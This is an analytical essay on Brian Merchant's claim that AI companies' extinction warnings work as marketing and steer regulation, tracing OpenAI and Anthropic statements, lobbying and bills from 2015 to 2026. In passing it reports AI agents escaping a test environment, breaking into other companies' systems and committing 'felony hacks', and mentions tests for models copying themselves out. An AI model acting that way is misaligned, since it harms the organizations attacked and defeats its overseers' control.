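# Brian Merchant's argument that AI doom talk serves the AI industry

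## What Merchant argued, from the 2023 columns to the newsletter

Brian Merchant is a technology journalist and a historian of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machinery in the early nineteenth century. Since 2023 he has argued that AI companies profit from frightening the public about their own products. Doom talk here means public statements that AI could cause human extinction, mass upheaval or some other catastrophe. In his account, executives who make such statements are advertising how powerful their technology is and drawing attention away from the damage AI already does to workers, artists and the public.

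Merchant was the technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times when he first made the argument. His history of the Luddites, *Blood in the Machine*, came out in September 2023. He now writes a newsletter of the same name, which has more than 45,000 subscribers.

The argument dates from the spring of 2023. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November, was the most talked-about product in the industry. Microsoft had struck a $10 billion deal with OpenAI and built OpenAI's technology into Bing. In late March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and hundreds of AI researchers signed it.

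The alarm drew on two ideas, existential risk and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's charter defines it by economically valuable work, which ties the company's goal to labor from the start. Many who worry about existential risk expect it to come from AGI or from something even more capable.

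People who study AI's dangers disagreed about which to put first. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) calls those who put extinction first "doomsayers" and those who start from present harms "reformers". The reformers include Joy Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, known for their work on bias in facial analysis software. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Garrison Lovely reported such researchers' argument that talk of extinction overstates what the companies' products can do and distracts from the harm they cause now. Merchant sides with the reformers, and he added to their case an account of who gains from talk of extinction.

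### The column of March 31, 2023

Merchant began by asking, in the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?*, why the head of a technology company would keep saying publicly how much his own product worried him. His main example was Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared". Justin Hendrix (2023) played the exchange in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*, a podcast interview with Merchant for the nonprofit outlet Tech Policy Press. Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI was a little bit scared. Asked whether he meant himself, he said yes, and added that if he claimed otherwise "you should either not trust me or be very unhappy" to see him in the job.

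Altman was offering his fear as a reason to trust him, but Merchant heard it as a description of OpenAI's product. A company that called its kettles dangerous would lose customers, but OpenAI sells power, and Merchant thought frightening people "isn't a concern when what you're selling is the fearsome power". The rest of the column is about whom the fear attracts and why they believe it.

Merchant argued that doom talk also draws in ordinary users by making them curious. If apparently careful scientists warn that a free new service might unravel the world, people will try it. Merchant told Hendrix that the "scary ethos" explained part of the interest in ChatGPT, by some measures one of the fastest-growing services ever. We can't tell from that growth how much of the interest came from fear and how much from novelty or usefulness, and Merchant had no comparable product launched without warnings.

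He did not expect these users to make OpenAI rich, and called the case for charging them a monthly fee "highly unproven". He expected the money to come from partnerships like Microsoft's and from contracts with large companies. A different fear helps win those deals. An executive who hears that AI is about to upend whole industries worries that competitors will cut their labor costs first. Merchant found a precedent in the work of David Noble, a historian of technology. According to Merchant, Noble showed that managers automated factories in the 1970s and 1980s largely because they feared missing out on what their rivals were sure to adopt, whether or not the machines proved very useful.

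Noble's history supports only part of the argument. It concerns factory managers' fear of competitors, not a fear that the new machine tools of 1978 might end the human race, so it fits warnings about jobs and upheaval well but warnings about extinction only loosely. Merchant's column moves between the two kinds. Alongside Altman's remark, he quoted Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on how easy it would one day be to do great harm with such models. He also discussed a working paper on jobs that OpenAI had written with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania. By his account, the paper found that about 19 percent of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models, a figure a sales team can use. Getting from "this could kill everyone" to "buy a corporate license" requires another premise, that buyers hear any statement of danger as a statement of capability.

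Merchant thought OpenAI's nonprofit past still gave it a "halo of respectability". Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research organization, promising work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For years, Merchant argued, journalists and scientists treated it as a research institute, with more respect and less scrutiny than a company would get. It added a profit-making arm in 2019, with a cap on returns, and by March 2023 it was keeping the workings of its newest model private, saying they were too powerful to share. Merchant's example was the jobs paper, which the press dutifully reported as research even though OpenAI sold the technology it studied. Dan Greene, who teaches information studies at the University of Maryland, told him that OpenAI was using the new tool "to tell its own fortune".

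Finally, Merchant accused OpenAI's leaders of inconsistency. If they believed what they said, he wrote, they would not attach the technology to a search engine within reach of billions of people: "you don't open the floodgates." He reported Altman's answer that OpenAI should release its systems early, so that it can make mistakes and deal with abuses while the stakes are still fairly low. Merchant replied that Altman was asking the public to trust a company that had become secretive and was working toward a projected $1 billion in revenue the following year.

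That reply gives a reason to distrust Altman's judgment, but it does not show that he faked his fear. Someone who sincerely expected dangerous AI could also believe, perhaps wrongly, that gradual public exposure was the safest approach. The charge of inconsistency is strongest against someone who agrees that wide release is reckless but does it anyway.

Merchant wanted his readers to "be nervous for the right reasons". He argued that employers would find the sales pitch attractive whether or not the software worked, and that the work of copywriters, coders and artists would then lose value. The systems could also produce discriminatory results, spread misinformation and violate artists' rights, at a time when several large technology companies had fired their AI ethics teams. He thought worry about an all-powerful AGI tended to "obscure those nearer-term types of concerns".

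Other critics cited the column within weeks. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology and the press, quoted it in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* alongside an older argument by Joseph Bernstein about Facebook. Bernstein argued that alarm over disinformation on the site had helped Facebook's pitch to advertisers, because advertisers would like nothing better than a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. Weiss-Blatt thought fear of superintelligence would work the same way on investors and future employees, whom Merchant's column had largely left out.

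### Making AI seem inevitable

On May 11, 2023, during the Hollywood screenwriters' strike, Merchant's Los Angeles Times column *Your boss wants AI to replace you* discussed how doom talk affects people who would never buy the product. He wrote that AI companies issue "apocalyptic claims" because they want AI to feel like the future and want people to believe that "resisting it is both futile and stupid". He added that the talk leaves out whom that future belongs to, which he said was Big Tech and, to a lesser degree, "your boss".

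The strike showed what resistance might look like. The Writers Guild of America had asked the studios to agree not to replace writers with AI, and the studios had offered annual meetings about technology. Writers on the picket line expected studios to generate a poor script with AI, treat it as source material and hire a writer at the lower rate for rewrites, rather than replace writers entirely. A worker who thinks AI will soon eliminate the whole profession has little reason to fight over rewrite fees, which were one of the things the writers could still bargain over.

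Part of Merchant's argument is historical. In the interview with Hendrix, he recalled Andrew Ure, an early theorist of the factory system who expected factories soon to run themselves and produce endless goods. As Merchant tells it, the Luddites fought the factory system more than the machines, and the system's promoters presented as progress what was a choice about how people would work.

Some doom talk implies that AI can be stopped, though. The signatories of the open letter predicted disaster and asked the world to call a halt. Merchant's point that doom talk makes AI feel unstoppable fits executives who warn of disaster and keep building, but not people who warn of it and want to stop.

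### What he conceded

In the April interview, Merchant conceded that he had "no doubt" that a large number of founders and experts were true believers. He did not know how conscious the strategy was, and said it would take an investigation inside OpenAI to find out. He described something closer to a profitable habit than to a plot. An executive makes an apocalyptic pronouncement, another news cycle follows, Musk says the technology must be stopped, and that feeds the next round. He thought the people at OpenAI had to be aware of this to some extent by then. He would not call them malicious, though he thought they might be reckless, given how much money was at stake.

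Hendrix also presented the case for OpenAI. The company had published papers on disinformation and on how its technology affects labor, and its leaders had gone out of their way to explain the dangers, whereas social media executives had taken some two decades and many subpoenas to do anything similar. Merchant agreed that OpenAI deserved some credit, but he was suspicious of the timing, because the most apocalyptic claims and the turn to secrecy had both come just as the company stood to make the most money.

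He took the idea of a pause seriously, too. He said that many people had thought it silly, but that it was now "on the table" and a government could impose one if it wanted to. He was "intensely skeptical" that the technology was as powerful as its makers claimed. He expected it to be a variation on 2023's text generators in ten years' time, but he still wanted society to keep the right to say no to it.

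Given these concessions, proof that the executives are sincere would not refute Merchant's argument. The version he gave Hendrix requires only that warnings bring attention and sales, and that this reward makes them more frequent and more lurid than they would otherwise be. This is more plausible than a version that requires cynical executives, but it is also harder to test, because a sincere believer and a salesman would say much the same things on television.

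### From jobs to extinction in the newsletter

In 2025 Merchant extended the argument to forecasts of mass unemployment, in a newsletter post titled *The "AI jobs apocalypse" is for the bosses*. He had already treated OpenAI's jobs paper as promotion, and had told Hendrix that in earlier automation booms, warnings that robots were coming for people's jobs had driven businesses to buy. Noble's managers fit this version of the argument well. But a warning about lost jobs can hardly distract from harm to workers, because that harm is its subject. Merchant's remaining complaint, from the strike column, is that such forecasts present layoffs as something technology does, when employers decide on them.

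Warnings of human extinction returned to the front pages in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and said that almost everyone at Anthropic and OpenAI believed their systems might "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Safety researchers still at both companies publicly agreed. Merchant responded in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'* (2026) that AI will not exterminate humanity and that the danger comes from the people and corporations who deploy it for surveillance, military targeting and replacing workers. He defined "doom marketing" there as the use of such warnings to impress a technology's power on "investors, partners, consumers, and the state". This list of audiences is longer than in 2023. The column had dealt with users and corporate buyers, and Hendrix had brought up investors in the interview.

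Merchant described existential risk in that post as the possibility that AI becomes "sentient or semi-sentient" and moves to exterminate humanity. Many people who take the risk seriously would reject that description. They worry that very capable systems could pursue goals people did not intend, which would not require sentience.

Coxon had anticipated the marketing charge. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote, in a post that Merchant reproduced in *AI may "kill all humans," industry leaders say* (2026). He added that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If he is right, the simplest form of Merchant's argument is backwards, since people who were exaggerating for effect would sound more frightened in public. But Coxon is only one witness, and a softened warning can still work as marketing. Merchant left open how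 much of the episode was doom marketing. He returned instead to the floodgates charge, now with higher stakes, and asked why the companies are still building if they see even an outside chance of killing everyone.

His other response that month, in the September 12 post, was a new suggestion that extinction fear might help the movement against big tech, because it reached a public already angry about data centers and the companies' behavior. Twelve days later, in *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026), he wrote that the same narrative left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit". He also recalled that the computer scientist John McCarthy had coined the term "artificial intelligence" to get money for a summer study in 1956. The two posts are in tension, because fear that recruits opponents of the industry is, to that extent, failing as a distraction, though companies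 could still profit from it in the meantime.

### Two claims, and where regulation comes in

Merchant usually combines the claim that doom talk attracts users, corporate customers and investors with the claim that it draws public attention and regulation away from present harms. Other writers in the fall of 2026 showed that the two claims can be made separately. Michael Serazio argued only that the warnings work as a sales pitch, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Natasha Lennard emphasized the diversion from present harms, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026). Richard Seymour made both claims in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

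The marketing claim and the diversion claim could each be true without the other. Doom talk might win OpenAI customers while the public went on worrying about jobs and bias as much as before. Or campaigners with no AI product to sell might crowd present harms out of the news. Weiss-Blatt was harshest about people of that kind, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Warnings can help sell AI even if they are true. But if the risk of extinction is serious, attention to it isn't simply wasted, and anyone making the diversion claim has to explain why present harms deserve that attention more. Merchant answers that the extinction scenario is false.

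Merchant was slow to be explicit about regulation. In March 2023 he wrote that the hype obscured nearer-term concerns, but he did not argue in that column or the May one that doom talk was steering lawmakers. The remedies in the May column were union contracts, lawsuits, and bans on AI material within creative industries. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Merchant quoted in March as a critic of claims about "human-competitive intelligence", went further at the time. She and her co-authors on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, responded to the open letter by stating that AI was already causing harm and that the harm came from the people and companies deploying it. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

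Merchant stated his argument most clearly on October 25, 2026, in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. Anthropic had been showing federal lawmakers a draft safety bill. According to the Politico report he quoted, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant called this regulatory capture, meaning that firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. He argued that Anthropic's leaders and staff had stirred up fear of extinction, and that the company was now answering that fear with a law that would require almost nothing of it, while "sapping the political will for more meaningful efforts". He noted that the summer's incidents of AI agents breaking into other organizations' systems would all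 have fallen below the bill's threshold. He also gave the bill almost no chance of passing in that form, so as of October he was describing an attempt at regulatory capture.

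## Whether company records show a sales pitch or a sincere belief

Merchant said in 2023 that it would take an investigation inside OpenAI to find out how deliberate its doom talk was. He has come closest to that with *AI Generated Business* (2024), a long report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. The report draws on OpenAI's announcements, press coverage and some of the founders' emails, which OpenAI published in 2024 while Musk was suing it.

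Merchant starts with Altman's answer to an interviewer who asked in the spring of 2019 how OpenAI would make money: "we have no idea". The company had told investors that once it built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, but Merchant thinks Altman meant it, and that OpenAI used a story about AGI in place of a business plan.

### OpenAI's language and its fundraising

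Merchant traced the words OpenAI used for its purpose from 2015 to 2024 and compared them with its fundraising. At its launch in December 2015, the company talked about "human-level AI" and the damage it might do. AGI became the central term in the charter of April 2018, two months after OpenAI announced that Musk was leaving and that it was looking for more funders. In February 2019, OpenAI showed reporters a new text generator, GPT-2, but withheld the full version from the public. In its headline, Wired called GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and Merchant reports that the news drew more interest than any from OpenAI since its founding. OpenAI launched its profit-making arm in March. In July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI put "beneficial AGI" in the headline of its announcement.

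Merchant concluded that OpenAI uses the term AGI most often "at crucial junctures in the company's fundraising history", or when it helps to remind the press of the stakes. He wrote that many people at OpenAI clearly believe in the risks, but that the risks "serve marketing purposes regardless". He also added to the 2023 column's point about frightened managers, arguing that the warnings advertise the seller as well as the product. A company known for worrying about dangerous AI can present itself as the only one fit to sell it, so a corporate buyer feels it is getting both the safest and the most powerful technology.

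The dates fit this story less tightly than Merchant suggests. He writes that the charter came "just before" the restructuring, but eleven months separated them. He also counts many kinds of events as crucial moments. When Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice in May 2024, he treats the company's next mention of AGI as a way to blunt the scandal. When OpenAI published a five-level scale of progress toward human-level AI that July, he suggests it was reassuring impatient corporate customers. A company growing that fast is nearly always raising money, facing a scandal or trying to keep customers. The largest deal in the timeline is an exception to the pattern, since, as Merchant points out, OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion in January 2023.

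To show that AGI talk clusters around fundraising, someone would have to count how often OpenAI used the term both when it was raising money and when it wasn't. Showing that the talk brought in money would also require comparing OpenAI with AI companies that raised money without it. Merchant mentions a $415 million investment in the French company Mistral, for instance, but does not examine what Mistral told its investors about the dangers of AI.

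The pattern also has an innocent explanation. Altman says OpenAI's leaders concluded in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year. People who believed that would naturally talk about AGI whenever they asked for money, because they needed the money to build it. The timing of their statements therefore can't distinguish them from people who talked about AGI just to attract money.

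Much of the language in the timeline isn't doom talk. The Microsoft announcement compared AGI to a combination of Curie, Turing and Bach and promised help with climate change and health care. Merchant notices this shift away from safety and toward power, but it makes the timeline better evidence of hype about benefits than of fear used as a sales pitch. GPT-2 is the clearest case of a warning followed closely by money, but OpenAI worried that people would use the model to generate deceptive text, a much smaller harm than extinction.

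The emails are better evidence of intent. In November 2015 Musk asked for two versions of the launch post, a longer one for recruits and one that would appeal to the general public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed". So the founders treated their public story as an asset, but Musk wanted goodwill, and nothing in that email is about frightening anyone.

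The AI Now Institute took up Merchant's argument in *The AGI Mythology*, which cites his report on how AGI is used as a pitch to investors. It also cites the case of Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence. By March 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, although it had no product to sell. They were paying for a promise about very powerful AI, with the danger implied in the company's name, and for Sutskever himself, one of the best-known scientists in the field. Nobody can say how much of the valuation came from each.

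### The argument over sincerity

The people Merchant accuses have mostly answered the charge that their warnings are marketing in general terms, without naming him. Coxon did so when he resigned. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company had kept informing the public about AI's risks "even when this gets us accused of hype".

One common reply is that the fear is much older than the products. Current Affairs' *The Singularity Prophets* (2020) quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that could design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Neither man was selling an AI product. Yudkowsky also reached his view long before the boom, and against his own inclinations.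 According to the magazine Arc, he declared in 1998 that his first allegiance was "to the Singularity, not humanity", and only later decided that a superintelligence without human values would kill everyone.

This history shows that AI companies did not invent the fear, but a company can still use a fear it did not invent. By the 2010s, some of the people who worried about AI and the people who invested in it knew each other. Peter Thiel, one of OpenAI's first backers, had earlier helped fund Yudkowsky's institute. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Merchant thinks the alarm of that period was partly a way to compete with Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014. Altman expressed both motives, fear of AI and rivalry with Google, in a May 2015 email to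 Musk. He doubted that anyone could stop AI from being built, and he thought it would be good if someone other than Google built it first.

Another reply is that many people who give these warnings have nothing to gain from AI sales, or have something to lose by speaking. David Futrelle, who works for neither company, urged readers of the left-wing magazine The Nation to be afraid and called for aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. They gave up little by signing, since the statement did not ask their own employers to stop, but Coxon and two other researchers gave up much more when they resigned that September.

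Merchant has already conceded most of this. He wrote in the same month that AI engineers commonly put the chance of an AI apocalypse at 10 to 25 percent. Because their fear is sincere, the crude version of his argument, that doom talk is only an act, is wrong. But the companies can still be rewarded for their employees' fear, which is the version he gave Hendrix.

Defenders of the companies also point out that industries usually hide the harm they do. Tobacco companies spent decades disputing the evidence on cancer, whereas AI executives volunteer that their product could kill everyone. The technology writer and investor Om Malik (2026) drew the opposite conclusion from the same contrast. Because "normal corporate behavior suppresses downside", he thought Anthropic's openness needed explaining, and he saw in it a carefully managed image of power.

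Malik's suspicion is reasonable because a dangerous AI capability can also be a selling point, whereas lung cancer is no part of what a smoker pays for. A model that can break into a power company's network, for example, can probably also find the security holes in a bank's. The essayist Rebecca Solnit, in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (2026), made a similar point about people who took Coxon's resignation for a publicity stunt: destructive power is still power, and some people find it exciting. But candor can also hurt AI companies in ways that Merchant's first column barely considered. It gives lawmakers a reason to act and, as he noticed himself in 2026, can create opponents.

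### OpenAI's board fires Altman

If a believer and a salesman say the same things, what they give up may tell them apart. OpenAI seemed to face such a test on November 17, 2023, when its board fired Altman. The board controlled the company through the original nonprofit, whose charter declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity".

It is doubtful that the board fired Altman over safety. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* quotes the board's official reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Sutskever, a board member, told employees the next day that the firing was necessary to make sure AGI benefits everyone, and some took this to mean that OpenAI was moving too fast. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, then told staff that safety had nothing to do with it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is worried about AI risk himself, reached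 the same conclusion in *OpenAI #12*. He attributed the firing to Altman's dishonesty and called the safety explanation "a false narrative", spread largely by Altman's allies and by people hostile to anyone who fears AI. If he is right, the firing was not a sacrifice of profit for safety.

The events that followed suit Merchant's argument better. The Columbia Journalism Review (2023) recounted that Microsoft offered Altman a job within days and OpenAI's employees began circulating a letter in protest. Altman soon returned, and most of the directors who had removed him left. In his AI Now report, Merchant described a board "purged of safety experts in favor of Larry Summers", the former Treasury secretary. He also repeated a later disclosure by Helen Toner, one of the departed directors, that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. The directors may have been sincere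 about their duty to humanity, but they had little control over the product. The episode shows that a company may not act on its leaders' fears even when those fears are sincere, though it doesn't show whether warnings sell AI.

### Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Small (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable 'Weapons We Can't Even Envision'* that the company said Mythos had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities and could be used against power grids and hospitals. Anthropic gave access to about 40 companies it had chosen.

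Critics saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a familiar trick. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quoted Brian Phillips of the Ringer, who called "too dangerous to release" a move the industry had made before. Naureckas's headline gave the rest of the implied pitch as "imagine what we can do for your hedge fund". The obvious precedent was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in full nine months after withholding it. In June, two months after withholding Mythos, Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5, which Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* described as Mythos with safety guardrails. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments companies use to measure a model's use). In November Anthropic sold shares to the public in the largest such offering on record.

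In eight months, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model, sold a version of it and raised a record sum. Like Merchant's similar timeline of OpenAI in 2019, this sequence is weak evidence of a sales pitch, because a company that sincerely thought Mythos dangerous would also have held it back, spent some weeks building guardrails, and then sold the safer version.

A claim that a model can break into computer systems can be tested, unlike a prediction of extinction. A comment published with the *Pacing the Frontier* statement cited two evaluations, CyberGym and ExploitGym, as evidence that the leading AI agents can find and exploit flaws in real software. Merchant, a critic of the companies, wrote in September that they had let their systems carry out "felony hacks of other companies". This evidence concerns leading models in general rather than Mythos, but it makes Anthropic's statements about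 Mythos more believable.

Several skeptics accepted that the model was good. Stratechery's author had some sympathy with those who call Anthropic's warnings scaremongering, but found Fable very impressive. On his business blog, Low (2026) quoted a commentator who thought Anthropic was right to take Mythos seriously, but also thought "You can't have this; it's too strong" was clever marketing.

AI progress has made Merchant's 2023 doubts about the technology's power out of date. In December 2024 he still called the bet on generative AI as cost-cutting software "deeply dubious", but less than two years later AI agents were breaking into real systems. By September 2026 he called the technology "sophisticated" and, in cybersecurity, "potentially disruptive to plenty of existing systems". He still denied that it would go rogue and kill everyone, and AI's skill at hacking doesn't show whether he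 is right about that.

This progress doesn't refute the claim that doom talk sells AI. A warning works as an advertisement if buyers take danger as a sign of capability, and it works better when the capability turns out to be real. But the progress makes the claim harder to prove. When the software barely worked, hype was a natural explanation for its sales. Companies now have an ordinary reason to pay for a model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities, and it is hard to know how many would have bought it without the warning. In 2023 Merchant also charged that OpenAI spoke of danger and released its product anyway. That charge fits Mythos less well, since Anthropic did hold the model back for a time.

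### Anthropic's delay and its share price

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. The share offering had raised $81 billion, Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions, and that no security incident had caused the delay. He claimed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

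*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reposts a passage in which Amodei called the delay very substantial because the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its models' abilities to working on safety.

Those who most fear AI were not impressed. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. He thought his model slightly underestimated the effect. Amodei had also promised that for 14 days after training each new frontier model, Anthropic would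 not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland thought this would matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The Swedish statistician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), compared Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

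Lifland's estimate measures how much time the world gains, not how much Anthropic loses, so it doesn't prove that the delay was only a gesture. A company could lose its lead over a close rival in six weeks, even if those six weeks did very little for anyone's safety.

Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed up almost 16 percent at $106.45, adding about $190 billion to the company's value in a day, according to Jeong Seung-pil (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24. The rise fits Merchant's argument closely. Less than three months earlier, he had written of the AI companies' "trillion-dollar value-inflating proclamations".

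But other things may have helped to raise the shares that day. The shares had fallen below their offer price of $83 the week before, and Jeong thought bargain hunters had helped to push them up. Other technology stocks rose too, including Alphabet, which gained 7.4 percent. Reuters had also reported that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which was another display of what its models could do. Jacobin had remarked in September that talk of human extinction "hasn't hurt business", and one day's trading supports that claim but not a stronger one. The delay is also poor evidence of sacrifice, since Anthropic's shareholders ended the day richer, although Amodei could not have counted on that when he decided to delay.

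## Whether lobbying and lawmaking show regulation being diverted

The claim that doom talk diverts regulation has two parts that can be checked against the record of lawmaking. The first is that AI companies use doom talk to get rules that suit them, and the second is that laws on catastrophic risk crowd out laws on present harms. Either could be true without the other. For example, a legislature might pass a weak law on catastrophic risk in the same year as a strict law on hiring software.

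### Altman asks for a license

On May 16, 2023, five days after Merchant's column on the writers' strike, Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Senator Dick Durbin could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them", according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023).

Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model copying itself onto outside computers. None of these proposals dealt with jobs, bias or artists' rights. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for systems closer to AGI. OpenAI could therefore support a strict law that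 would not have applied to ChatGPT as it then was. This part of the hearing best fits Merchant's argument.

Altman was vaguer about present harms. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to commit to not training on artists' copyrighted work without their consent, he said that creators deserved control over their work and should benefit from the technology, but he didn't commit. When Senator Richard Blumenthal called mass job losses his biggest nightmare, Altman said he expected GPT-4 to eliminate some jobs entirely and was "very optimistic about how great the jobs of the future will be". He left softening the effects mostly to government.

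The hearing is a poor example of distraction, though, because extinction barely came up. Blumenthal read Altman's 2015 sentence about the threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI companies who also testified, pointed out that Altman had never named his worst fear. Altman then said only that the industry could do "significant harm to the world". The senators asked him about elections, local news, music, privacy and children. He agreed that AI-generated images should carry labels and that a national privacy law would be good.

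Critics associate licensing with regulatory capture because it can protect large companies from smaller rivals. Altman asked the senators to exempt start-ups, open-source developers and individual researchers below some threshold of computing power or capability. That would reduce the protection, although a start-up would need a license just as it became a serious competitor. Christina Montgomery of IBM, by contrast, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, because she did not want to slow "regulation to address real risks right now". Her proposal would have left the underlying models unregulated, so a focus on present harms can also benefit a company.

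### OpenAI in Brussels and after

OpenAI lobbied in Europe for weaker rules on the products it was selling. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) draws on documents Time obtained from the European Commission. The draft AI Act put strict requirements, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI told officials that GPT-3, ChatGPT's precursor, was not high-risk in itself. It opposed an amendment that would have classed generators of realistic text and images as high-risk. It also asked for exceptions in education and employment that would exempt, for instance, software for drafting job descriptions.

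OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

The documents show that OpenAI privately resisted the kind of regulation it publicly asked for, and some of the rules it resisted concerned hiring and schools. They don't show that doom talk helped it resist them. OpenAI wrote its paper about two months before ChatGPT came out, and based its argument on the safeguards it already had, not the danger of extinction. In May 2023, when such warnings were prominent, Altman used a more ordinary form of pressure on Brussels, saying that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply. He then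 took it back.

In May 2025 Altman reversed himself in Washington as well. He told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Fortune (2025) reported that the hearing was about outmaneuvering China. One guess, in the LessWrong forum post *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes".

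Sam Altman was still lobbying against required approval in June 2026. The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* reported that he wanted Congress to pay for more government testing instead. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that by September OpenAI was asking for mandatory national rules, including "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee.

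The government can require an evaluation without having a veto, so OpenAI may not have contradicted its June position. But a company using fear to obtain a licensing system would be unlikely to have dropped the idea within two years. OpenAI has been opportunistic, mostly asking for whatever was politically comfortable at the time, and it hasn't yet obtained any federal law.

### SB 1047 and Lovely's reply

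A California bill, SB 1047, would have given AI companies that warned of catastrophe a legal duty to guard against it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and it covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The bill defined catastrophe as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the state could have sued companies that neglected their duties. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with extinction risk, helped write the bill.

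OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking him to veto it. *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*, from Garrison Lovely's newsletter Obsolete, called their letter "full of industry talking points". Supporters included Elon Musk, who owned an AI company, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, which had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI copies of its members, also backed the bill.

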